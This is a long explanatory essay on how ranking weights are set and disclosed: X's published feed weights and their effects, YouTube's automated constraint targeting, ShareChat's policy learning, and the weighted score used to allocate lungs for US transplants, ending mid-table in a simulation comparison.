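If the December figures are right, X made the penalty for "not interested" 29% larger and the reward for a like 42% larger. The penalty therefore fell from 86 to 79 times the size of the reward for a like, but it grew relative to the rewards for a copied link or a new follow, which stayed the same. The increase in the penalty alone doesn't show that X was getting tougher on unwanted posts across the board.

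### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that a single report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's developers added a note to the code on August 14 to correct this.

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the post's score, and the possible report subtracts 0.00001 × 234 = 0.00234, which is less than a quarter as much.

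The 468-to-1 ratio applies to expected likes and expected reports. If X considers the post for 100,000 such viewers, the model predicts 2,000 likes and one report. The expected report cancels 468 of the expected likes, leaving the equivalent of 1,532. The penalty becomes severe when the predicted chance of a report is fairly high. At a chance of 0.1%, the report term is −0.234, and offsetting it would take a 47% chance of a like.

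A crowd therefore cannot sink a post through this formula just by reporting it many times. X says in its comments on the code that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. It also counts a reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or the training of the model, which lie outside the formula.

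X also adjusts its weights for how rare an action is, as Twitter's engineers did when they first set the weights, so each number reflects both how much X values the action and how often it happens. According to the August 14 note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

If the score were the expected value of showing a post, the weights would need no adjustment for rarity, because the probabilities already account for it. Since X also adjusts for rarity, a published weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, and a reader cannot separate the two. For example, the weight on copying a link is 20, which is 40 times the weight on a like. If people copy links a fortieth as often as they like posts, the two actions contribute equally on average, and the whole difference in weight could be due to rarity. If people copy links a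 tenth as often, link copying contributes four times as much as likes, apparently because X wants it to.

A reader would need the average predicted probability of every action to tell these cases apart. X gives a rough figure for reports, which are less than a thousandth as frequent as likes. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, so the average report term is less than 0.468 times the size of the average like term. The report weight therefore has less influence on a typical post than the like weight, which is one of the smallest in the table.

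The weight on time spent on a post is only 0.004, but it applies to every second. If the model supplies plain seconds, ten expected seconds would add 0.04, four times as much as a 2% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale its predictions first, so the comparison is uncertain. Either way, X now gives some credit for time spent, which the Knight First Amendment Institute had praised Twitter for apparently leaving out.

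### Settings outside the table

X adjusts the weighted sum several times before showing a feed, and each adjustment involves a value judgment. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, so these posts must score a third higher to tie with an original post from a followed account. If several candidate posts are by the same author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. X can also raise a post with few views by an author with few followers to around fifteenth place.

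Another step balances score against variety. It has one setting, which runs from 0 (only variety counts) to 1 (only the score counts), and X had it at 0.65 in August. That setting may well affect what people see more than the difference between a weight of 4 and a weight of 5, but the press coverage was mostly about likes and reports.

Some settings also depend on the user's experimental group, according to Antipov. Two people could therefore have feeds with somewhat different rules, and a single table would not describe both.

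### What the ranking did to people's feeds

The weights show what X rewards, but not what users get as a result. Two studies measured that from outside the company.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023, shortly before it first published its weights. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Each user judged both feeds rather than being randomly assigned to one, so differences in whom people followed or how they answered surveys could not explain the results.

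The tweets the ranker selected were angrier and more partisan than those in the chronological feed. Effects were measured in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the chronological tweets varied. Expressed anger was 0.47 SD higher overall and 0.75 SD higher among political tweets. Hostility toward the other political side was 0.24 SD higher, and users felt worse about that side after reading the selected tweets. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users very slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent and stated preference conflicted on politics.

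The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets at a single point in time. The audit compared one whole feed with another, so it cannot show how much of the anger was due to the weight on replies.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labeled the values each post expressed. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts the participants followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely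 to reach the For You feed.

The researchers compared the results with each person's own ranking of values, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The posts of followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For the values that the ranker amplified, the average was −0.150. X favored posts that expressed conformity to rules, security and tradition, and disfavored those that expressed caring or concern for everyone. The negative correlation is weak, but one might have expected a personalized ranker to improve on people's own choice of accounts.

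The table shows how well the ranker's selection and people's own reactions matched their stated values.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranker amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted things they agreed with, but Democrats in particular often replied to things they disagreed with. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with a post, the ranker treats the reply as interest, and users then see more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates this by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

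The weights suggest that replies can shape a feed even though they were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. Likes and reposts made up the rest, so likes were at most about 14 times as common as replies. At the 2023 weights, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, replies would add at least about twice as much to the total score as likes. At the August 2026 weights, where a reply normally counts ten times as much as a like, replies would add at least 73% as much as likes. These estimates are rough because they assume that the sample is typical and that the model's predictions match what people do.

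The evidence for the loop is thin. The engagement data with value labels consist of 961 events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. They take the weight on replies from the 2023 file, and X may have changed it by the fall of 2024. A replication confirmed the gap between the parties but found a slightly positive correlation (0.037) for Republicans. Stated values are also an imperfect standard, because people may describe themselves as more caring than they are. As one remedy, the team has built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by a user's stated values, but it could create what Epstein calls value echo chambers.

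Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the system had once favored replies but that "this is no longer true." 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his explanation that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more infuriating posts. He said that in July X therefore gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. A larger weight for friends' posts could have that effect by pushing strangers' provocative posts down the feed.

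X had published its code, so outsiders could compare the statement with the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the boost as an extra 15 points on top of the usual 5, which multiplies the weight by four, not fifteen. The boost applies only to original posts, and only when the viewer and the poster follow each other. Even without it, a reply's weight of 5 is ten times that of a like, which may be partly because replies are rarer. Bier gave no measurements of the claimed drop in ragebait, and outsiders cannot confirm it from the code.

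### Whether publication makes X accountable

X argues that openness lets people judge the system for themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's goal of letting users find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair." Keith Coleman, the vice president of product, told TechCrunch that X wanted people to audit and criticize the code, and that the company would listen. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that some researchers, whom X did not name, had seen the code before its release.

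This openness made it possible to check Bier's boost. It also lets critics examine a filter that X added for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations. They can see the reason for the filter too, because the developers quoted the relevant law in a comment above the code. Facebook's users learned of comparable decisions only because an employee leaked documents. X is also testing a page called "Under the Hood," where some users can download a summary of any labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts.

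All of this assumes that X runs the public code, which outsiders cannot check. Even an accurate list can go out of date, because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted about the 2023 release. A feed that looks wrong does not prove that the published weights are false, because an observer doesn't know what probabilities the model predicted for that viewer. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists further gaps, including the live model's trained numbers, Grok's instructions for classifying posts, and several cutoffs that X had blanked out. In late November, X reportedly added a rule that stops counting predicted replies for posts written to attract them, but left the final switch for the rule out of the public code, so readers can't tell whether it is on. The outside review that Musk promised in July would address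 this problem if the reviewers could inspect the live system and keep doing so as it changed.

X has published more weights than reasons for them. It fully documented the boost for friends' posts, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found only one change in the August code that X had explained from beginning to end. The penalty for "not interested" reportedly went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is an increase of almost exactly 5%. Such round percentages look more like choices someone made than a recalculation from measured frequencies. If so, someone at X decided several times to penalize unwanted posts more heavily, but we can't tell from the numbers alone who it was or what they hoped to achieve.

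Facebook's usual argument for secrecy was that people would exploit the weights, and X's experience gives it some support. Within days of the release, Social Media Today advised brands that they could best maximize reach by encouraging re-sharing, especially through copied links. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide, gave similar advice but argued that creators could beg for likes but not for copied links. By December the public code reportedly contained a check for "copy link bait," so X at least expected creators to try. A large weight attracts manipulation, as in the model by Milli, Pierson and Garg, and publishing a weight of 20 shows producers which behavior to target. But secrecy had not protected Facebook, where publishers and political parties worked out from their own traffic that quarrels increased their reach. Publication probably speeds up gaming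 and spreads it to smaller accounts, but it also helps critics notice which behaviors are easy to fake.

Coleman also said that X's engineers would consider pull requests, which are code changes proposed by outsiders. Coleman said it would be "cool" for the algorithm to be "by the public" as well as visible to it. In 2023, the first pull request on Twitter's newly opened code had already proposed a smaller bonus for verified users. X would still decide which changes to accept, and only people who can program are likely to propose them. Outsiders also cannot run the live experiments that would show what a new weight does, so they would have to argue for it without the evidence that X's staff can gather.

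Open-source projects usually have another safeguard, because dissatisfied users can copy the code and run their own version. X's license allows this, but as a Slashdot commenter pointed out, a copy of the ranker is of little use without X's users and their posts. Someone who dislikes the weight on replies can read it, criticize it, suggest another or leave the platform.

X decides whether the public can read its weights. European law imposes some disclosure duties on large platforms, but X chose to publish these weights. It published them in 2023, left them out in January and May 2026, and restored them in August, and it can leave them out again.

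## YouTube's minimum levels for secondary objectives

X's engineers choose weights and then see how they affect the feed. For some objectives, YouTube's engineers instead set the lowest result they will accept on a measure, and a program searches for weights that achieve it. Researchers at Google, which owns YouTube, have published the method in some detail, but not the minimum levels.

### The weight inside a floor

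A ranker with one floor has to solve this problem:

maximize P subject to S ≥ ε

P is the main objective, S is a secondary one and ε is the floor. The textbook approach folds the two lines into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = P + λ(S − ε), with λ ≥ 0

L gains λ for every unit of S above the floor and loses λ for every unit below it. Once λ is fixed, λε is a constant and doesn't affect which ranking maximizes L. Maximizing L is therefore the same as maximizing P + λS, a weighted sum with weights of 1 on P and λ on S. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives the same derivation for a ceiling instead of a floor, and matches each multiplier to the ceiling level it enforces.

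At the best ranking, a small increase in S must reduce P by exactly λ times that increase, or another ranking would improve L. So λ = −dP/dS, which is the shadow price of the floor.

Suppose a video service cares mainly about satisfaction but also wants small channels to get a decent share of recommendations. With no minimum share, small channels get 10% and satisfaction is at its maximum of 100. Raising their share to s percent lowers satisfaction to 100 − (s − 10)²/20. The shadow price is the rate at which satisfaction falls as the minimum rises, which is (s − 10)/10. A 20% minimum lowers satisfaction by 5 points and has a shadow price of 1, while a 30% minimum lowers it by 20 points and has a shadow price of 2.

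Suppose engineers retrain the model, and the share that small channels would get without a floor changes. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the results are as follows.

| Share without a floor | Weight needed for 20% | Satisfaction lost at that weight | Share if the weight stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 4% | 1.6 | 12.8 | 14% |
| 14% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 24% |
| 22% | 0 | 0 | 32% |

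In the second row, small channels drop to 14% under a fixed weight, although nobody decided to give them lower priority. With a floor they keep their 20%, but the weight rises to 1.6 and the loss of satisfaction more than doubles. In the third row, the new model ranks small channels higher, and with a floor the whole benefit goes to satisfaction. In the last row, the floor has no effect, so it causes no loss of satisfaction.

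Floors and weights match exactly here because the front bulges outward. Where the front bends inward, as with the three posts in the first section, a floor can select an option that no weight would.

A program can find λ by adjusting it repeatedly. In *LWGR* (2026), a recommender with a ceiling on one measure, training raises the multiplier when the measure exceeds the ceiling and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. For a floor, the rule would be λ ← max(0, λ + η(ε − S)), where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and a share of 14%, which is 6 points below the floor, the new λ is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. This example reaches the right value in one step by luck, whereas real systems need many steps.

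### The Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's engineers came to floors through a practical nuisance. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe the ranker that YouTube introduced on its watch page, where suggestions appear beside a playing video, and later on its home page and in Shorts. It gives each video the score

p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × (R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ)

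The fraction is the chance that a user who looks at the video and reacts will click rather than leave. Each R is a "lift," the expected future reward if the user clicks minus the expected reward if the user leaves the list. R₁ measures satisfaction, and the rest measure secondary objectives.

Subtracting the value of leaving matters because people who leave one list often come back through another part of YouTube. When the engineers set that value to zero, the watch page's contribution rose by 0.2% but the top-line metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46%, so a team judged only by its own page would have preferred the worse version.

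The first release had fixed weights. Engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model's architecture, even when the change had nothing to do with the tradeoff. They then made the weights part of training, to find the smallest secondary terms that keep the combined score sufficiently correlated with each secondary reward. An architecture change that had moved a secondary objective by 13.15% under the fixed weights moved it by 1.46% under the new method.

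The minimum in this system applies to a correlation, not to something a user would notice, such as the share of a certain kind of video. People still had to choose settings, and Wu and colleagues report tuning some of them, including "constraint weights," in live experiments.

### Automated Constraint Targeting, step by step

The successor puts the floors on estimates of the metrics themselves. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, call it Automated Constraint Targeting and state the problem as

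minimize ‖W‖² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary metric i

W is the list of weights on the secondary metrics, and ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares. If every weight is zero, the ranking is whatever the original score produces. The program runs through five steps:

1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two random videos from the candidates and shows them in prominent positions. Ordinary logs would be misleading, because they mostly record how people respond to videos the current ranker already favors.
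2. For any proposed set of weights, the program scores both videos in each recorded pair and calls the higher one the winner. Its estimate of a metric is the average over all winners. If the metric is likes and users liked 320 of 10,000 winners, the estimate is 3.2%. The program can try thousands of weights on the same records without showing anybody a new feed.
3. It goes through a grid of possible weights and discards those that miss a floor.
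4. From the remainder it picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.
5. It exports the resulting formula for live use, and repeats the process regularly, for example every day. The production system and every experimental version each get their own weights.

The second step requires a metric that has a value for each video, such as likes. The variety of a whole page does not obviously have a value for each video, so a minimum level of variety would need some other estimate.

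Searching the full grid would also take 3.2 million trials if each of five weights had twenty possible values. The general method therefore searches small groups of related objectives together, and YouTube's production version takes one objective at a time, which would need only 100 trials in this example. The published search checks only the current group's minimums, so a later weight could in principle push an earlier metric back below its minimum. Chang and colleagues respond that their metrics are only weakly correlated. When they reversed the order for two of them, the first metric got the same weight as before.

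The program keeps the weights small and leaves out the main objective P, on the assumption that a ranking close to the original will also be good for P. With one minimum level, this should give the same result as the Lagrangian, provided the original score is already the best one for P and a larger weight always raises S. With several minimum levels, the results can differ because two weights of the same size may reduce satisfaction by very different amounts.

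Which weights count as small also depends on the units. Suppose the weights (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1) both meet all the minimum levels. Their sums of squares are 0.25 and 0.26, so the program picks the first pair. If an engineer then records the second quantity in units ten times larger, the weights that produce the same two rankings become (0.3, 4) and (0.5, 1), and the program picks the second pair. The 2024 method avoided this by minimizing the size of each weighted term, in which the units cancel.

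### How well the floors held

Chang and colleagues tested the method on live traffic, using model versions they had altered to disturb a secondary metric. They compared a weight set by hand with weights the program chose.

| Metric | Fixed weight | Automated Constraint Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| First ("a video property") | −13.40% | −2.25% |
| Second (ranking of video formats) | +0.39% | +0.03% |

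The program removed about five-sixths of the drop in the first metric. The remaining drop was still nearly three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes, so the metric can still fall slightly below its minimum level.

In the second result, the altered version was supposed to lower the metric, but with a fixed weight the metric rose, and the program brought it back almost to where it began. A search for the smallest sufficient weights would be expected to do this, since a metric already above its minimum needs less weight. It also means that the minimum acted as a target, so anyone who would have gained from the extra 0.39% did not get it.

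The method depends on the estimates from random pairs. Across 100 past A/B tests, in which different users got different versions of the system, the estimated change in the first metric correlated at 0.82 with the actual change. That is accurate enough to be a useful guide, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and Chang and colleagues give no such figure for the second metric. They also don't report how maintaining the minimum levels affected user satisfaction, which readers would need to know to judge whether the minimums were worthwhile.

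Other systems described as having floors enforce them less strictly. *Equity by Design?* (2026) studies markets where producers need a minimum of exposure, and one of its methods penalizes the square of any shortfall instead of forbidding it. This penalty is tiny near the floor, so the optimum falls below it. In the small-channels example, a penalty of half the squared shortfall would produce a share of 19.1% instead of 20%.

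*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at Kuaishou to maximize watch time while keeping responses such as likes and shares above minimum levels. The researchers chose minimums partly because weights that accurately reflect preferences are hard to quantify. Searching for the multipliers needed to enforce several minimums took too long, so they first trained a model to increase interactions, then trained the main model for watch time while discouraging it from straying too far from the first. In the live test, watch time rose by 0.379% and shares by 3.376%, while comments fell by 0.619%. The fall in comments is small by the company's standards, but the method did not guarantee the minimums in the live product.

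### Tuning every weight toward one measure

A company can also avoid choosing weights by naming one long-term result and letting a program find the weights that improve it most. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) did this at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*. ShareChat's ranker used a weighted sum of predictions for nine behaviors, including likes, shares and the end of a session. The researchers treated the choice of weights as an action and looked for the one that would most improve a "North Star" such as retention or growth.

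They gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded three weeks of behavior. To estimate how a new set of weights would do, they used the same records but counted some users more heavily than others. If the new policy would choose certain weights twice as often as the experiment had, the users who had received those weights counted double:

estimated result = average of (new probability / old probability) × observed result

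Some candidates get high estimates by luck, and a program that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick those. Jeunen and colleagues therefore maximized a cautious lower bound on the result.

Retention itself was too noisy. The confidence interval for its estimated improvement reached 300%, which no change in recommendations could plausibly achieve. *SaFRO* (2026), on ranking in short-video search, also describes measures of long-term retention as coarse, noisy and slow to arrive. ShareChat's researchers replaced retention with a "learnt reward," a mix of metrics fitted to past experiments to detect changes in the North Star more reliably. They then ran two-week live tests on two platforms, with 6.4 million and 10 million users. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

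| Measure | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The program improved its target in both tests. Retention clearly rose only on platform B, where each feed had its own weights, and even there the gain may be close to zero. The old weights were hard to beat because the company had already fitted them to retention and adjusted them by hand over several rounds. Still, "retention" in these tests meant the share of users who opened the app the next day, which is a short period for a North Star metric.

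People choose the long-term measure in ShareChat's method, and the main objective and minimum levels in YouTube's. The difference matters most for a value that does not improve the long-term measure. Suppose accurate health information has no effect on whether people return. Tuning for retention then provides no reason to give it any weight, and if it bores people slightly, the best weight is negative. A minimum level for accurate information would hold even if it reduced retention somewhat, until somebody lowered it. But a team that sets minimum levels has to know in advance which values need protection, whereas tuning toward one measure can reveal that a neglected signal matters a good deal.

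### Who sets the floors

Chang and colleagues take the minimum levels as given and don't say who chose them. The closest public account is *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the paper on constraint targeting. It describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that propose changes to YouTube's ranker, write the code and run live experiments. One agent found settings for four reward parameters in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics they cared about. Another changed the reward formula by adding a factor for whether the user is actively engaged.

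The limits are in the agent's prompt. The published version, with the metrics' names removed, lists the metrics to maximize "in order of importance" and adds guardrails such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%." Engineers presumably write the prompt, though managers may have decided the limits first. An instruction to a language model is a weaker safeguard than the explicit check in constraint targeting. Engineers review the results at the end, and Wang and colleagues expect engineers' work to shift toward defining guardrails and ethical constraints. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system for automating recommender research that also has a human launch review before a change reaches all users.

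Higher up in the company, the evidence is mostly about the main objective. In 2013 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). At the California trial where this goal came up, a YouTube executive named Goodrow testified that the service "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people value, according to the newspaper Dawn, while the plaintiff's lawyer showed internal documents that made engagement a priority. In March 2026 the jury found YouTube and Meta negligent in the design of their platforms. YouTube has appealed (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

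Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that company-wide metrics guided most business and technical decisions, including staff pay. YouTube had added a metric for "quality watch time" but was still working out what quality meant. The company declined to comment on the metric.

In its public statements, YouTube describes what it tries to recommend more or less often, but gives no minimum levels for these objectives. *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) announced more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation, and reported a 70% average drop, which YouTube did not promise to maintain. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021), YouTube said it had consulted specialists in child development and children's media to draw up principles for good children's videos, and used these principles to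 decide what to recommend more. Outsiders therefore had some part in defining an objective, but nothing in the answer suggests that they set a minimum for it.

European law could in theory make the levels public. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose and adopt effective measures against them. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examines YouTube's assessment and finds that it lists safeguards in the recommender among its measures, but gives no data that would let an outsider tell whether they reduce risk.

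### What a public floor would and wouldn't reveal

A floor is easier to state in public than a weight, and it stays the same when the model changes. A weight of 1.6 on small channels may become 0.6 after the next retraining, but "at least 20% of recommendations" still means the same thing. Outsiders can also check a floor by collecting a sample of feeds and counting, whereas readers of X's published code have to trust that X runs it. This works only for things outsiders can count, so a floor on predicted satisfaction would be as opaque as a weight.

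The choice of minimum level also needs a justification, which is easiest to give when an outside standard, such as a legal duty or a medical guideline, defines what is enough. YouTube's tests appear to have used the existing production system as the reference point. That is sensible for engineers who want to compare two models fairly, but requiring a new model to do no worse than the current one only preserves whatever tradeoff an earlier team chose. Facebook's leadership applied a similar rule to meaningful social interactions, which protected engagement from efforts to reduce false content.

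A floor also treats closing the last fraction of a point below it as worth any loss in the main objective, which few people would say they believe about small channels. The published floor doesn't show how large that loss is. In the example, the public promise stays at 20% while the loss in satisfaction grows from 5 points to 12.8, without anyone announcing or deciding it. A company could correct this by publishing the floor's shadow price, the satisfaction lost by raising the floor one point. The daily weights can't supply this number, since they come from a search that ignores the main objective. But YouTube already computes separate weights for every experimental version, so it could run one version with the floor a point higher and measure the difference. For the small channels, that test would show a loss of about 1.05 points of satisfaction with the original model and 1.65 with the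 model whose unassisted share is 4%.

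## Weighing need, survival and fairness in US transplant lists

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Since March 2023, the OPTN has ranked lung patients by a weighted sum called the composite allocation score. The weights are public, and so are many of the survey results, simulations and votes behind them.

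The earlier rules sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age, and compared their medical need only within a class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the board's vote, gives the example of a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor, with a compatible blood type, who could not move ahead of a healthier patient 249 miles away whose blood type was identical to the donor's.

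### How the score ranks two patients

When a donor's lungs become available, each medically suitable patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each of eight attributes. The patient's score is the weighted sum of these ratings, with a maximum of 100. The weights below come from HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* and took effect in May 2026.

| Attribute | Weight | Who gets the full rating |
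|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.61 | A patient with almost no time left without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 23.61 | A patient expected to live the full five years after it |
| Childhood | 18.89 | Anyone who joined the list before turning 18 |
| Placement efficiency | 15.00 | A patient whose hospital is next to the donor's |
| Blood type | 4.72 | A patient with type O |
| Antibodies | 4.72 | A patient whose immune system would attack almost any donor's lungs |
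| Height | 4.72 | A patient whom almost no donor's lungs would fit |
| Past organ donation | 4.72 | Anyone who gave an organ while alive |

Suppose a patient aged 12 or over can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, and s days of the five years after one. The ratings are

urgency = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

survival = s / 1,826

The survival rating is a straight line, so every extra day counts the same, while the urgency rating is a curve that rises faster as time runs out. Miller and Alcorn explain that when a day passes, a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of the remaining chance of an offer, but a patient who can wait 100 days loses only 1%.

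Dana and Luis are two invented adults. Without a transplant, Dana can expect to live 100 days of the next year, and Luis 200. After a transplant, Dana can expect to live 1,300 days, and Luis 1,350. Dana's hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor, and Luis's is 40. They are alike in everything else, so the table leaves out the other attributes. Before May 2026, urgency and survival each had a weight of 25, and efficiency had a weight of 10.

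| | Dana, efficiency at 10 | Luis, efficiency at 10 | Dana, efficiency at 15 | Luis, efficiency at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 3.42 | 9.20 | 3.23 |
| Survival | 17.80 | 18.48 | 16.81 | 17.46 |
| Efficiency | 5.50 | 9.84 | 8.25 | 14.76 |
| Total | 33.04 | 31.74 | 34.26 | 35.45 |

Dana comes first under the old weights and Luis under the new ones. Both halves of the table convert distance into a rating using the current curve, which OPTN introduced together with the new weights. Under the previous curve, which penalized a 700-mile trip less, Dana would have led by 3.5 points with efficiency at 10 and by 2.2 points with efficiency at 15. For these two patients, the order reverses only with both the new curve and the new weight.

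A high weight does not guarantee much influence on a patient's rank. Survival after transplant has a larger weight than being under 18 when joining the list, but patients' scores for survival differ less. The three example candidates in HRSA's guide have expected survival between 1,270 and 1,650 days, a difference worth only 4.9 points, while joining the list at 17 instead of 18 is worth 18.9 points.

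### Asking people to compare pairs

In 2018 OPTN's board decided to move toward scores of this kind, and left the details for lungs to a committee made up largely of transplant professionals. Federal rules limited the committee's choice of goals. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* ties the score's five goals (urgency, survival after transplant, biology, patient access and efficiency) to a 1984 law and a federal regulation. The regulation requires, for example, that allocation policies avoid futile transplants and promote access, but it doesn't set how much each goal should count.

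Researchers first worked out which weights the old rules implied. Distance accounted for 81% of the ranking of patients for adult donors' lungs, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. Nobody had chosen these weights, which followed from sorting patients by distance first.

The committee then invited the public to take part in an analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for deriving weights from comparisons between pairs. Participants saw two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and judged which should matter more, all else being equal. In the standard method they also say how many times as important it is. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival and six times as important as distance, and survival four times as important as distance. The answers go into a table, with the reciprocals filling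 the other half:

| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. Dividing each mean by the sum of the three means gives the weights. Saaty's method uses the table's principal eigenvector instead, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes. The answers in the example are slightly inconsistent, because two times four is eight, but the third answer is six. The method spreads such inconsistencies over all the weights, and analysts can discard answers that contradict each other too badly.

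The exercise had 196 participants. Miller and Alcorn report that participants generally put children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match ahead of efficiency and past organ donation. People associated with organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and handle the flights and phone calls needed to place them, were the exception and ranked efficiency higher.

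| | Survey | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | about 25% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | about 25% | 25% |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | about 40% | 15% |
| Childhood | 20% | 20% |
| Past organ donation | about 12% | 5% |
| Efficiency | 10% | 10% |

The survey figures, which appear in different parts of the briefing, add up to 132%, so they cannot all belong to one set of weights. The figure for biology is the most likely not to belong with the others. The other five leave only 8% for biology, and the two trial weightings that the committee considered closest to the survey gave it 17%. So it is unclear whether the committee gave biology much less weight than the respondents wanted or somewhat more.

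The committee clearly departed from the survey on past donors. It reasoned that past donors very rarely need a lung, that their urgency rating would already reflect any harm from the donation, and that giving them a 12% weight would take points from other patients.

One objection to the exercise is that it mostly reached insiders. Anyone could take part, but OPTN advertised it on its own website, at its regional meetings, and through professional societies and patient organizations. In its wider outreach, the committee consulted 18 patient and donor-family groups as well as eight professional bodies, so doctors were not the only people with a say. But this did less to include people with lung disease who never get onto a waiting list and have no reason to read a transplant network's website. A panel chosen by lot would at least have given them a chance of being selected.

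### Simulating the results

Because a survey cannot show how a set of weights will affect patients, the committee turned to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which runs past donor and patient records through a computer model under different rules. Each set of weights produces results such as deaths on the waiting list and distance traveled. The undominated results, which no other simulated result improves on in one measure without being worse in another, give an estimate of the Pareto front.

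The committee requested simulations of four weightings in the first round and six in the second. The table shows the second-round weightings, which all gave biology 15%, childhood 20% and past donation 5%, but divided the rest differently.

| Urgency : survival | Efficiency weight | Waiting-list deaths | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
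| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| 1 : 1 | 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| 1 : 1 | 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 |
| 1 : 1 | 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| 2 : 1 | 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |
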